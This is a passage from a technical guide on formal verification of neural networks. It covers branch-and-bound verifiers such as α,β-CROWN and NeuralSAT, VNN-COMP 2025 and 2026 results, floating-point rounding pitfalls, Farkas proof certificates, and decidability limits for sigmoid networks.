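Verifiers for larger networks combine these steps into a search called branch and bound:

1. Look for a counterexample by running the network on promising inputs, usually by following the gradient of the output towards a violation. If one turns up, stop and report "violated".
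2. Compute a bound on the output for the whole region.
3. If the bound proves the property, discard the region.
4. Otherwise, split the region into two cases, either by fixing an unstable neuron as on or off or by cutting the range of one input in half.
5. Repeat for each case. If no cases remain, report "holds".

In the max network, the first bound is 1.5, so the search splits the neuron. Both cases have a bound of 1, and the search ends after three bound calculations.

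With many unstable neurons, the order of the splits matters a lot. A common rule is to split the neuron whose relaxation adds most to the bound. The top edge of the triangle is furthest above ReLU at $z = 0$, where the gap is $-ul/(u-l)$. For the max network this gap is 0.5, which is the difference between the bound of 1.5 and the true maximum of 1. In a larger network, the verifier multiplies each neuron's gap by the size of its coefficient in the output bound.

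Halving an input range narrows the bounds throughout the network, and many neurons become stable at the same time. This works well with few inputs. Halving the range of each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network once makes 32 boxes, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a small colour photo would make $2^{3072}$. Verifiers therefore split neurons instead of inputs for images.

The search is complete for ReLU networks if it splits neurons, for the same reason that Reluplex is complete. Once every unstable neuron is fixed, only linear problems remain, and linear programming can decide any that the bounds leave undecided.

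Halving inputs does not give the same guarantee. On a small box in the corner of the max network's region, where both inputs lie between $1 - d$ and 1, interval arithmetic bounds $y$ by $1 + d$ and the triangle bounds it by $1 + d/2$. Both bounds stay above the limit of 1 however small $d$ gets, so the search never ends. If the limit were 1.01, seven halvings of each input would be enough for interval arithmetic, since $1/128$ is less than 0.01. A property that holds with some margin is much easier to prove by halving inputs.

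### α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, has won both of the last two VNN-COMP competitions. It pushes linear bounds backwards through the network, from the output to the inputs, and adjusts them to be as tight as possible.

The α stands for a free choice in the lower bound. For an unstable neuron, $h \ge \alpha z$ is true for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Suppose we want to prove that the max network returns at least 0.5 whenever $x_1$ is at least 0.5. Then

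$$y \ge \alpha(x_1 - x_2) + x_2 = \alpha x_1 + (1 - \alpha)x_2,$$

which is smallest at $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0$, where it equals $\alpha/2$. With $\alpha = 0$ the bound is useless, but with $\alpha = 1$ it proves the property without any split.

The β carries the split constraints. Suppose we want to prove that $y$ is never less than $x_1$, and we have split the neuron. In the "off" case, $y - x_1 = x_2 - x_1$, which can be as low as $-1$ over the whole box. But the neuron is off only when $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$, and the bound has ignored this. Adding $\beta(x_1 - x_2)$ with $\beta \ge 0$ can only lower the expression in this case, so the result is still a valid lower bound:

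$$y - x_1 \ge (x_2 - x_1) + \beta(x_1 - x_2) = (1 - \beta)(x_2 - x_1)$$

With $\beta = 1$ the bound is 0, which proves the case. In a network this small, $\alpha = 1$ would have been enough for a proof without splitting. In deeper networks, the verifier often needs both good slopes and splitting.

α,β-CROWN improves all the α and β values by gradient ascent, the same kind of method that trains networks. Every allowed value gives a valid bound, so stopping early can only make the bound looser. The calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, and a graphics processor (GPU) can do them for many cases at once. This is a large part of the advantage over solving a separate linear program for each case.

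The tool also adds cutting planes, inequalities that link several neurons and exclude combinations that the separate triangles allow. For smaller networks, it can pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, along with the tight bounds $l$ and $u$ it has computed for each neuron. In 2025, the developers added a method that removes parts of a case that the bounds have already ruled out. Kaulen and colleagues repeat the developers' claim that this more than halved the running time for networks used to prove a controller stable.

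### NeuralSAT

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, organises the search like a SAT solver. It uses a true-or-false variable to represent whether each ReLU is on or off, and calculates bounds where an SMT solver would use an arithmetic procedure.

Suppose NeuralSAT sets neuron 2 on, then neuron 4 on and neuron 9 off, and the bounds now exclude a counterexample. If this contradiction doesn't depend on neuron 2, the solver learns the clause "neuron 4 is off or neuron 9 is on". When it later sets neuron 2 off and neuron 4 on, the clause forces neuron 9 on. Plain branch and bound would compute the bounds again for neuron 4 on and neuron 9 off.

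Since there are finitely many neurons and each learned clause excludes only cases without counterexamples, the search remains complete.

### VNN-COMP 2025

The organisers of VNN-COMP run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost. In 2025, a team could choose a machine with 64 processor cores and no GPU, or one with fewer cores and a GPU. Developers chose their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test sets. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits within one benchmark add up to at most six hours.

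A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150 points, and a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, for a maximum of 1,600 over the 16 regular benchmarks. Speed earns no bonus. Eight teams entered and one withdrew during the evaluation.

| Tool | Instances solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 1,566.9 |
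| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 1,430.2 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 1,228.4 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 987.2 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 740.3 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 593.3 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 796.4 |

SobolBox searches for counterexamples by sampling, and its "holds" answers are not proofs.

The number of solved instances depends heavily on one benchmark, a set of small sentence classifiers that supplied 1,080 instances, or 42% of the winner's total. The results on thirteen of the sixteen benchmarks show more clearly where the difficulty lies.

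| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Image generation | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Databases and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 194 | 120 |
| Encoded propositional formulas | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
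| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,070 |
| Remaining useful life | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Digits under shear distortion | 342,000–855,000 | 792 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Malware classification | 0.1–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 | 150 | 146 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Digits and small photos | 0.6 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 153 | 152 |
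| Photos in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 129 | 112 |

The other three benchmarks were a classifier that sorts small photos into 200 classes, two-input networks with a special lattice structure, and a soundness test with hidden counterexamples.

α,β-CROWN left 99 of the instances in the table unsolved, and all 99 come from classifiers of ordinary images. Some of this is by design, since the CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that a simple linear bound can verify. The scores on CIFAR-100 are also unreliable, because NNV received credit for proving 190 of the 200 properties, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29.

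The formulas are encoded using the construction from the proof that verification is NP-complete. Half of them are unsatisfiable. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA proved all 50 of these unsatisfiable, while PyRAT proved only 9. Formulas of this size, with up to 100 variables, are easy for an ordinary SAT solver.

Progress is clearest on ACAS Xu. In 2017, Reluplex took about ten days of computing time to solve 166 pairs of networks and properties, and it timed out on five more. The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances, and allows 116 seconds for each. Three tools solved every instance, finding that the property holds in 139 and fails in 47. One of them, nnenum, ran without a GPU, so GPUs do not fully explain the speedup.

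### VNN-COMP 2026

The 2026 competition had 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won again and solved 94% of them.

| Tool | All regular (3,373) | ACAS Xu (186) | Digits and small photos (180) | CIFAR-100 (200) | Hard certified networks (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 186 | 152 | 160 | 38 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 186 | 152 | 158 | 33 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 186 | 150 | 119 | 16 |
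| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 183 | 151 | 137 | 20 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 92 | 147 | 33 | 11 |

Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new verifier, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines most of the techniques described above. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in 2026 were again those that compute linear bounds on a GPU inside a branch-and-bound search.

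SuperSimple is a useful baseline because it never splits. It searches for a counterexample, computes linear bounds with optimised slopes, and returns "unknown" if the bounds don't prove the property. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982. So a basic search finds most counterexamples, but most proofs require branching. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple, which ran on a machine without a GPU.

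### Network size and region size

The number of parameters is a poor measure of how much a tool has verified. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary, each over a small range. The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 properties range from changes to a single pixel to small changes to all 150,528 input values. Proving one of them would cover only small changes to one photo.

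The regions for images are small in physical terms too. In the moving-camera benchmark, the camera shifts by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by about 0.00025 degrees. The image-classifying transformers must keep their answer when each colour value changes by at most 1/255, a single step in an ordinary 8-bit image.

Proofs that cover all possible states exist only for tiny networks. Safety certificates for controllers must hold throughout a bounded state space, and the networks in these proofs have at most a few thousand parameters and six inputs.

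Current language models are far beyond the reach of these methods. They are transformers, and the competition's two image-classifying transformers have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Their designers reduced them to two or three layers and replaced the usual normalisation with one that is easier to verify. A language model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is more than ten thousand times larger than either. Some of the image generators are larger transformers than these classifiers, but only five of their inputs vary.

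In the sentence-classification benchmark, a language model converts each sentence into numbers, and a classifier with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons judges, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The proofs cover only the classifier. The benchmark's designers generated paraphrases of each sentence and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. A proof covers every point in the box, including many that no sentence produces, but not paraphrases that land outside it. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 647 of the 1,080 boxes, though some of these counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence.

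### Choosing a tool

For a ReLU network with up to about ten inputs, most tools are good enough. Nine of the thirteen tools solved at least 95% of the ACAS Xu instances in 2026. nnenum is convenient here because it doesn't need a GPU.

For image classifiers, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck had a clear lead in 2026, and both need a GPU to perform well. α,β-CROWN's own developers chose its settings for the competition, so a newcomer may get worse results. Kaulen built SuperSimple partly because the leading tools are hard to configure. NeuralSAT's developers say that it requires no tuning, which may matter more than a few percentage points in the competition results.

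Fewer tools support layers other than ReLU. α,β-CROWN supports sigmoid, tanh and trigonometric functions, and PyRAT supports sigmoid and softmax. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA each solved every instance of the distorted-digit benchmark, whose networks contain sigmoids. But a sigmoid remains curved no matter how often the verifier splits its range, so the argument that the search must end does not apply.

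The choice of tool can also depend on licences. α,β-CROWN uses the commercial solver Gurobi for some problems, CORA and NNV require MATLAB, and PyRAT is closed-source, though free for academic research.

With any tool, it makes sense to start with a counterexample search and a simple bound. Both take little time, and if they settle the question, nothing else needs to be configured.

### Training a network that is easier to verify

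If the network isn't final yet, changing how it is trained may help more than changing the verifier. Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the network classifies each example correctly. Interval training uses interval arithmetic to bound the network's scores over a small box around each example, then adjusts the weights so that the correct class's lower bound exceeds every other class's upper bound. Because this penalises loose bounds, training favours weights for which simple bounds are tight and fewer neurons are unstable.

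Tjeng and colleagues compared two small convolutional networks. The one trained with proved bounds had far fewer unstable neurons and was almost forty times faster to verify.

Rewriting a network can also make it harder to verify, even when the function it computes stays the same. Ladner and colleagues describe a program called Relusplitter that does this by turning stable neurons into unstable ones. The difficulty of verification therefore depends on how the weights represent the function as well as on the function itself.

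Training for verifiability reduces accuracy. A 2026 benchmark used six convolutional networks trained with a mix of interval training and adversarial examples. In the table below, certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no change within the radius alters the class. Each proof had a limit of 1,000 seconds.

| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
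|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Ordinary training reaches well over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, though often with larger networks. In the table, the standard network's accuracy falls by 26 percentage points when the radius increases from 2/255 to 8/255. Timeouts also fall, from 6.58% to 1.34%, even though the regions are larger, presumably because training for the larger radius produces networks with tighter bounds.

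Whether special training justifies the loss of accuracy depends on the task. A collision-avoidance network with five inputs can probably be verified without it, so there is little reason to give up accuracy. An image classifier that must come with a proof may need special training.

### Reading a timeout

Because of timeouts, the results don't establish which of the two CIFAR-10 networks for radius 2/255 is more robust. The standard network was easier to verify and has the higher certified accuracy, at 66.04% against 60.28% for the wide one, but the properties that timed out may still be true. If all of them were true, the figures would be 72.62% for the standard network and 74.61% for the wide one, reversing the order.

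If branch and bound times out, the worst bound among the remaining cases is still a valid bound for the whole region. A search on the max network that stopped before its first split would still have proved that $y$ is at most 1.5. If the tool reports this bound, an engineer can see how close the proof came to succeeding, and a slightly weaker property may be good enough.

When the tool splits inputs, every box it has discarded is also proved safe. An engineer can also divide the region by hand and run each part separately. The parts that finish remain proved, and for those that time out, the engineer can search harder for a counterexample or try a different tool.

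## Checking that the solver's verdict is right

A solver can return a wrong verdict because its code contains a bug, the encoding doesn't match the network, or rounding errors change the result in a close case. Running the network on the counterexample is enough to check a "violated" verdict, but a "holds" verdict needs a proof certificate or a good reason to trust the solver.

### Replaying a counterexample

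A counterexample should be replayed on the deployed network, with its scaling code, on the product's own hardware. The replay has to confirm that the input lies in the stated region and that the output breaks the property. Comparing the output with the value the solver computed also helps, because a large difference usually points to an encoding error, such as the solver and the product scaling the inputs differently.

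Rounding alone can make a point returned by the solver fail the check that it lies inside the input region. Computers cannot store 0.1 exactly in binary, and the nearest 32-bit number is about 0.1000000015. If the region's upper bound is 0.1 and the solver returns a point on that edge, the stored input lies just outside the region. The remedy is to round the input inwards and run the network again.

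Counterexamples close to the limit are harder to check. While evaluating VNN-COMP 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. They had not seen this in earlier competitions, so they published two sets of results. In the first, a counterexample counts only if it violates the property with no tolerance when replayed, while the second allows a tolerance of one millionth. The table gives the number of incorrect or unsupported answers under each rule.

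| Tool | Zero tolerance | Tolerance of one millionth |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN, nnenum | 0 | 0 |

SobolBox has by far the most, but its developer openly describes its "holds" answers as unsound.

The more lenient rule produces more errors because it is lenient only towards counterexamples, and each counterexample it accepts can contradict another tool's "holds". For all five tools with errors, the increase in errors equals the drop in accepted "holds" answers. Some of the rejected answers may well have been right. For example, the max network from the earlier sections never exceeds 1 on inputs between 0 and 1. It returns exactly 1 on (1, 0), so with a tolerance of one millionth, (1, 0) would pass as a counterexample to that property.

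Ladner and colleagues changed the rule in 2026 for this reason. The input must now lie exactly in the region, and the organisers replay it on a CPU with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample no longer counts against tools that answered "holds".

Under the new rule, a new tool called Agate had 955 incorrect or unsupported answers, NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. Five other tools had between 1 and 14, including α,β-CROWN with 1. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid. Replay caught those errors. The two reports list the same version of NeuralSAT for both years, so its rise from 5 to 94 probably comes from the new benchmarks and rules.

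The remaining five tools had no recorded errors, but they may have made undetected ones, because on most benchmarks the organisers can only detect a wrong "holds" if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

If a counterexample's output is within a millionth of the limit, the property has no useful margin there. That is worth fixing whichever side of the limit the output is on, so an engineer doesn't need to determine which.

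### Rounding

Most solvers reason about real numbers, while the deployed network typically uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. The computer rounds after every operation, so the order of operations matters. For example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 ($2^{24}$) gives a number that needs 25 significant binary digits, which the computer rounds back to 16,777,216. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, while adding 2 once gives 16,777,218.

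Processors add numbers in different orders, and software libraries offer several algorithms for the same convolution, so the same weights and input can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding error can invalidate a proof. They used MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, on image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples. For certain images, MIPVerify reported that no change within the allowed size could alter the class. Jia and Rinard found changes within that size that did alter the class when the network was run, using several standard implementations on CPUs and GPUs. They deliberately searched for images where the proved margin was smaller than the rounding error, so the experiment does not measure how often a proof fails by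 accident. However, it shows that such a proof gives no guarantee against someone who can choose the inputs.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that making the solver round carefully is not enough to solve the problem. A verifier can correctly bound the exact output of a network and still fail to bound the output that a particular machine computes. Suppose a neuron adds $2^{24}$, 1, 1 and $-2^{24}$. The exact sum is 2, and a verifier that calculates with 64-bit numbers gets 2 without any rounding. A 32-bit machine that adds from left to right gets 0, which is outside the verifier's bound.

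Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the order and precision of the machine's arithmetic, and these networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. This is a risk for anyone who receives a network from an untrusted supplier, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network.

For a network trained in good faith, a margin helps. When a computer adds $n$ products in 32-bit arithmetic, in whatever order, the error is at most about

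$$n \cdot 2^{-24} \cdot (|w_1x_1| + \dots + |w_nx_n|),$$

as long as no number becomes too large or too small to represent normally. For a neuron with 50 inputs, as in the ACAS Xu networks, this is about three millionths of the sum in brackets. An engineer can carry these errors through the layers, add them up at the output and prove the property with a limit that is stricter by that amount. For the neuron that adds $2^{24}$, 1, 1 and $-2^{24}$, the formula allows an error of about 8, so it would give warning.

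The formula covers plain sums of products. Some fast convolution algorithms rearrange the calculation and make larger errors. Jia and Rinard note that the effect of extending such bounds to these algorithms still needed study. Szász and colleagues argue that bounding what a real machine computes takes significantly more computation than bounding the exact function.

Some verifiers do account for rounding. PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic, but only when it runs on a CPU. Another option is to avoid floating-point numbers in the deployed network. Jia and Rinard recommend quantised networks, which calculate with whole numbers. The binarised networks described earlier are an extreme case of these.

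### Verifying the code itself

One can try to verify the program that the device will run, instead of proving a property of an ideal network and then accounting for rounding. General-purpose software verifiers already model floating-point arithmetic bit by bit. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them on 912 small C programs, from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

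On the real numbers, the activation function SoftSign, $x/(|x|+1)$, never falls as $x$ rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, SoftSign of 15 is 0.9375, but SoftSign of 15.00000286 is 0.93749994, because the second input's denominator, 16.00000286, rounds up to 16.0000038. A solver for real arithmetic would therefore prove that SoftSign is monotone even though the deployed function is not.

On average, a verifier gave the correct verdict for only 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so roughly one definite answer in five was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Supplying code for mathematical functions such as tanh made little difference, although Manino and colleagues had suspected that missing support for these functions was part of the problem. The tools improved considerably between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark came out. The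 annual software verification competition has included the new version since its 2026 edition.

For small pieces of code, a simpler method is to test every possible input. A function of one 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion inputs, which a computer can try in full. Manino and colleagues used this method to establish the correct answers for their activation functions. Exhaustive testing is not feasible for a network with five inputs.

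### Testing a solver on known answers

Besides rounding errors, solvers have bugs, because they are large programs written for speed. A wrong "holds" is easy to miss because the right answer is usually unknown. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on networks whose properties are all false by construction, so a verifier that answers "holds" has a bug. Its 26 networks were trained to misclassify 206 chosen inputs and classify most other inputs correctly. Ordinary attacks don't find the chosen inputs, so a verifier can't rely on such attacks to find a counterexample and has to run its proof procedure.

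The benchmark exposed real bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, which are among the best-known verifiers. VNN-COMP 2026 included 60 instances of this kind. The competition's benchmark of encoded propositional formulas also has known answers.

Most benchmarks are useless for checking whether a solver's verdict is right. The image-transformer benchmark, for example, leaves out nearly all instances for which an attack finds a counterexample, so a program that always answered "holds" would score very well. The benchmark comes with a warning that it may fail to reveal unsound verifiers for this reason.

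Users can make a small test of this kind for their own network by running the network on a few thousand inputs from the region, noting the highest output and having the solver try to prove a limit slightly below it. A verdict of "holds" would be wrong, because at least one of those inputs exceeds the limit. For the max network, a limit of 0.99 would work. If the solver reports bounds for individual neurons, users can also check that the values from the test runs lie inside them. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, has this check built in. Passing these tests doesn't prove that the solver is sound, but they take minutes and can catch an encoding error that would otherwise invalidate the results.

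### A certificate for one case

A proof certificate removes the need to trust the solver. If a set of linear constraints has no solution, multiplying the constraints by suitable numbers and adding them up always gives an impossible statement, such as $0 \le -1$. The list of multipliers is the proof certificate, called a Farkas certificate after the mathematician Gyula Farkas.

Take the property that the max network's output $y$ is at most 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. If the unstable neuron is on, then $y = x_1$. A counterexample in this case would have to satisfy three constraints:

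$$y - x_1 = 0, \qquad x_1 \le 1, \qquad -y < -1.$$

The third is $y > 1$ with the signs reversed. Adding all three cancels the variables and leaves $0 < 0$, so the multipliers 1, 1 and 1 prove that this case contains no counterexample.

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, sets out what a checker must test when every constraint has the form "expression ≤ number":

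1. No multiplier is negative, because a negative one would turn an inequality round.
2. All the variables cancel.
3. The sum of the right-hand sides is negative.

If a strict inequality contributes to the sum, as here, a right-hand side of zero is enough. Equations may have negative multipliers.

The solver does the hard part, finding the multipliers, which the simplex method can supply when it finds a contradiction. The checker only multiplies and adds, with no search or heuristics, so it can be short enough for a person to read.

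### From certificates to a proof tree

A ReLU network has many cases, and the proof needs a certificate for each. The certificates form a tree that follows the solver's search. Each branching point splits one neuron into its on and off cases, and each leaf has a certificate showing that its constraints contradict each other. The max network has one unstable neuron, with input $z$ and output $h$, so its tree has one split and two leaves.

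| Leaf | Constraints to add up, each with multiplier 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron on | $y - h - x_2 = 0$, $\;h - z = 0$, $\;z - x_1 + x_2 = 0$, $\;x_1 \le 1$, $\;-y < -1$ | $0 < 0$ |
| Neuron off | $y - h - x_2 = 0$, $\;h \le 0$, $\;x_2 \le 1$, $\;-y < -1$ | $0 < 0$ |

The checker confirms that every split in the tree covers both states of a neuron, that every leaf uses only constraints available at that point, and that those constraints add up to a contradiction. If someone deleted the second leaf, the checker would detect the missing case.

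Solvers also derive some bounds without a case split. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ReLU neuron whose output is at most 5 and whose input is known only to be at most 7. ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged, so the input can't exceed 5 either. Adding up linear constraints cannot justify this step, because it depends on the shape of ReLU. The proof therefore records the step as a lemma, with a certificate for the bound it starts from, and the checker has a separate rule for each such step.

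These proofs get large. In Marabou's encoding, an ACAS Xu network has about 600 equations, and each certificate has one multiplier per equation. Reluplex needed about 37,000 splits per network for property 1. A proof with that many leaves would contain over 20 million multipliers, not counting lemmas.

### Marabou's proofs and their checkers

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added proof trees to Marabou. For each variable, the modified solver stores the multipliers that justify the current bounds, so it can write a certificate as soon as it reaches a contradiction. The evaluation covered 113 queries for which Marabou had returned "holds". The checker accepted all but 77 of the leaves in the proof trees. Rounding errors in Marabou probably caused the failures. If a leaf is rejected, the property remains unproved until someone proves that case by other means.

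Marabou's proofs cover only the simplified query, because the simplification step produces no proof. A bug in that step could change the query's meaning, and the checker would then accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

The checker can also be wrong. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* points out that Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it has the same weakness as the solver it checks. Functional programming languages make it easier to write a checker with precise arithmetic and to prove that it is sound. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents such a checker for Marabou's proof trees. Imandra combines a functional language with a theorem prover, and the checker's correctness rests on an Imandra proof that certificates of this kind imply a contradiction.

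A Farkas certificate proves a property of the network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network rounds its results. Even with a perfect checker, the deployed network still needs either a margin that covers the rounding error or an analysis of its own arithmetic.

### Smaller proofs

Much of a typical proof is superfluous, because the solver records every lemma it derives in case a later step uses it. Isac and colleagues remove the unused lemmas. When the solver closes a leaf, their algorithm marks the lemmas that established the bounds used in the leaf's certificate. It then does the same for the certificates of those lemmas, and so on back to the original constraints. In a small example in the paper, the solver derives two lemmas, but the final contradiction depends on only one. A further step looks for lemmas that the proof uses but could do without.

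The best version of the algorithm made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%. It added between 7% and 20% to the solver's running time. It works leaf by leaf during the search, so unused lemmas don't accumulate in memory.

In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose proving the property for a smaller network instead. Suppose two neurons always output values between 2.0 and 2.1, and a neuron in the next layer multiplies them by 3 and by −1. Together they contribute between 3.9 and 4.3 to that neuron's input. The smaller network replaces the two neurons with a bias on the next-layer neuron that can take any value in that range. For any input, the smaller network's possible outputs include the original's output, so a property that holds for the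 smaller network also holds for the original.

The complete proof then has two parts, one proving the property for the smaller network and one showing that the smaller network covers the original. If the smaller network has a counterexample that the original lacks, the algorithm restores some detail and tries again. Elboher and colleagues describe this as work in progress and leave the evaluation for later, so nobody yet knows how much it saves.

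Verdicts on ReLU networks still usually come without a proof. VNN-COMP accepts a "holds" verdict without one, and its organisers named mandatory proofs as a long-term goal in both 2025 and 2026. Proof support is more advanced for binarised networks because SAT solvers commonly produce certificates, as they did in the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

### Judging a claim of verification

Someone who reads that a network "has been formally verified" can ask the following questions.

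1. **Which file did they verify?** The developers should be able to show that the verified file and the one in the product are identical, or explain why the difference doesn't matter.
2. **What exactly is the property?** Ask for the region in physical units and for one concrete input inside it, which also rules out an empty region.
3. **How many queries ended in each verdict?** "We found no violations" may mean that half the queries timed out.
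4. **Which tool did they use, and in which mode?** NNV and its successor n2v, for example, have a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.
5. **Did they replay the counterexamples on the product?** If they dismissed any as harmless, there should be a written reason for each.
6. **Is there a certificate for every "holds"?** If so, find out who wrote the checker, whether it calculates exactly, whether it accepted every leaf and whether the proof starts from the original query or a simplified one.
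7. **If there are no certificates, did a second solver agree?** The two should not share code. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN both compute their bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA, so a bug there could mislead both.
8. **Did the solver pass a test with a known answer on this network?** A limit slightly below an output that the network is known to produce is enough.
9. **How large is the margin?** It should exceed a calculated bound on the rounding error for the hardware and libraries in the product. If the network comes from an untrusted source, a margin that merely looks comfortable is not enough.

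## Networks and rule languages for which no decision procedure is known or possible

An exact verifier for a ReLU network always finishes in principle, because the network has a fixed number of inputs and can be split into finitely many linear cases. A network with sigmoid activations cannot be split this way, and a recurrent network, a transformer or a rule engine may accept inputs of any length, which leaves infinitely many cases to check. Mathematicians have proved that no decision procedure exists for some of these components. For others, the question is open, or a procedure exists but takes far too long.

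### Sigmoid networks with one hidden layer

The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, uses an exponential, which linear real arithmetic lacks. Polynomial real arithmetic is a richer logic that allows variables to be multiplied. Alfred Tarski proved that it is decidable, although multiplication makes whole-number arithmetic undecidable. Bollig reports that a later, faster algorithm takes doubly exponential time.

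Polynomial arithmetic has no exponentials either, but Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, show how to remove them from a network with one hidden layer. Take the neuron $h = \sigma(2x_1 - x_2)$, with both inputs between 0 and $\ln 2$ (about 0.69). Its exponential splits into a product:

$$e^{-(2x_1 - x_2)} = (e^{-x_1})^2 \cdot e^{x_2}$$

Now let $y_1$ stand for $e^{-x_1}$ and $z_2$ for $e^{x_2}$. The neuron becomes

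$$h\,(1 + y_1^2 z_2) = 1, \qquad \tfrac12 \le y_1 \le 1, \qquad 1 \le z_2 \le 2.$$

This is a polynomial formula, and it gives a maximum of exactly 0.8, at $y_1 = \tfrac12$ and $z_2 = 1$. If another neuron needs $e^{-x_2}$, we add a variable $y_2$ with $y_2z_2 = 1$. If the weights are fractions, we first rescale the inputs by a common denominator.

The theorem requires certain constants to be rational, including $e^b$ for every bias $b$. The example uses $\ln 2$ as a limit because a limit of 1 would introduce the irrational number $e$ into the formula. Ivanov and colleagues consider the condition mild because a tiny change to the parameters can satisfy it, but the proof then applies to a slightly different network.

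One can also keep the original parameters. If they and the input limits are rational, all these constants are whole-number powers of a single number $c = e^{1/D}$, where $D$ is a whole number. Tarski's algorithm can then eliminate every variable, leaving only the signs of certain polynomials in $c$ to determine. No nonzero polynomial with whole-number coefficients is zero at $c$, so calculating $c$ to enough digits determines every sign.

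The substitution works because $x_1$ and $x_2$ appear only inside exponentials. It fails for a property such as "$h$ is at most $x_1$". It also fails if the network has a second hidden layer, because $h$ then appears both in $e^{-h}$ and on its own in the first layer's equation.

### Deeper networks and Tarski's exponential problem

With two or more hidden layers, the formula needs real arithmetic with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Tarski asked whether this logic is decidable, and the question has been open since the 1950s. An algorithm that decides this logic would also verify sigmoid and tanh networks of any depth, since $y = \sigma(x)$ is equivalent to $y(1+e^x) = e^x$.

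*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that an algorithm able to verify every network that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, defined as $\ln(\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+1)$, would settle Tarski's question of whether the first-order theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is decidable.

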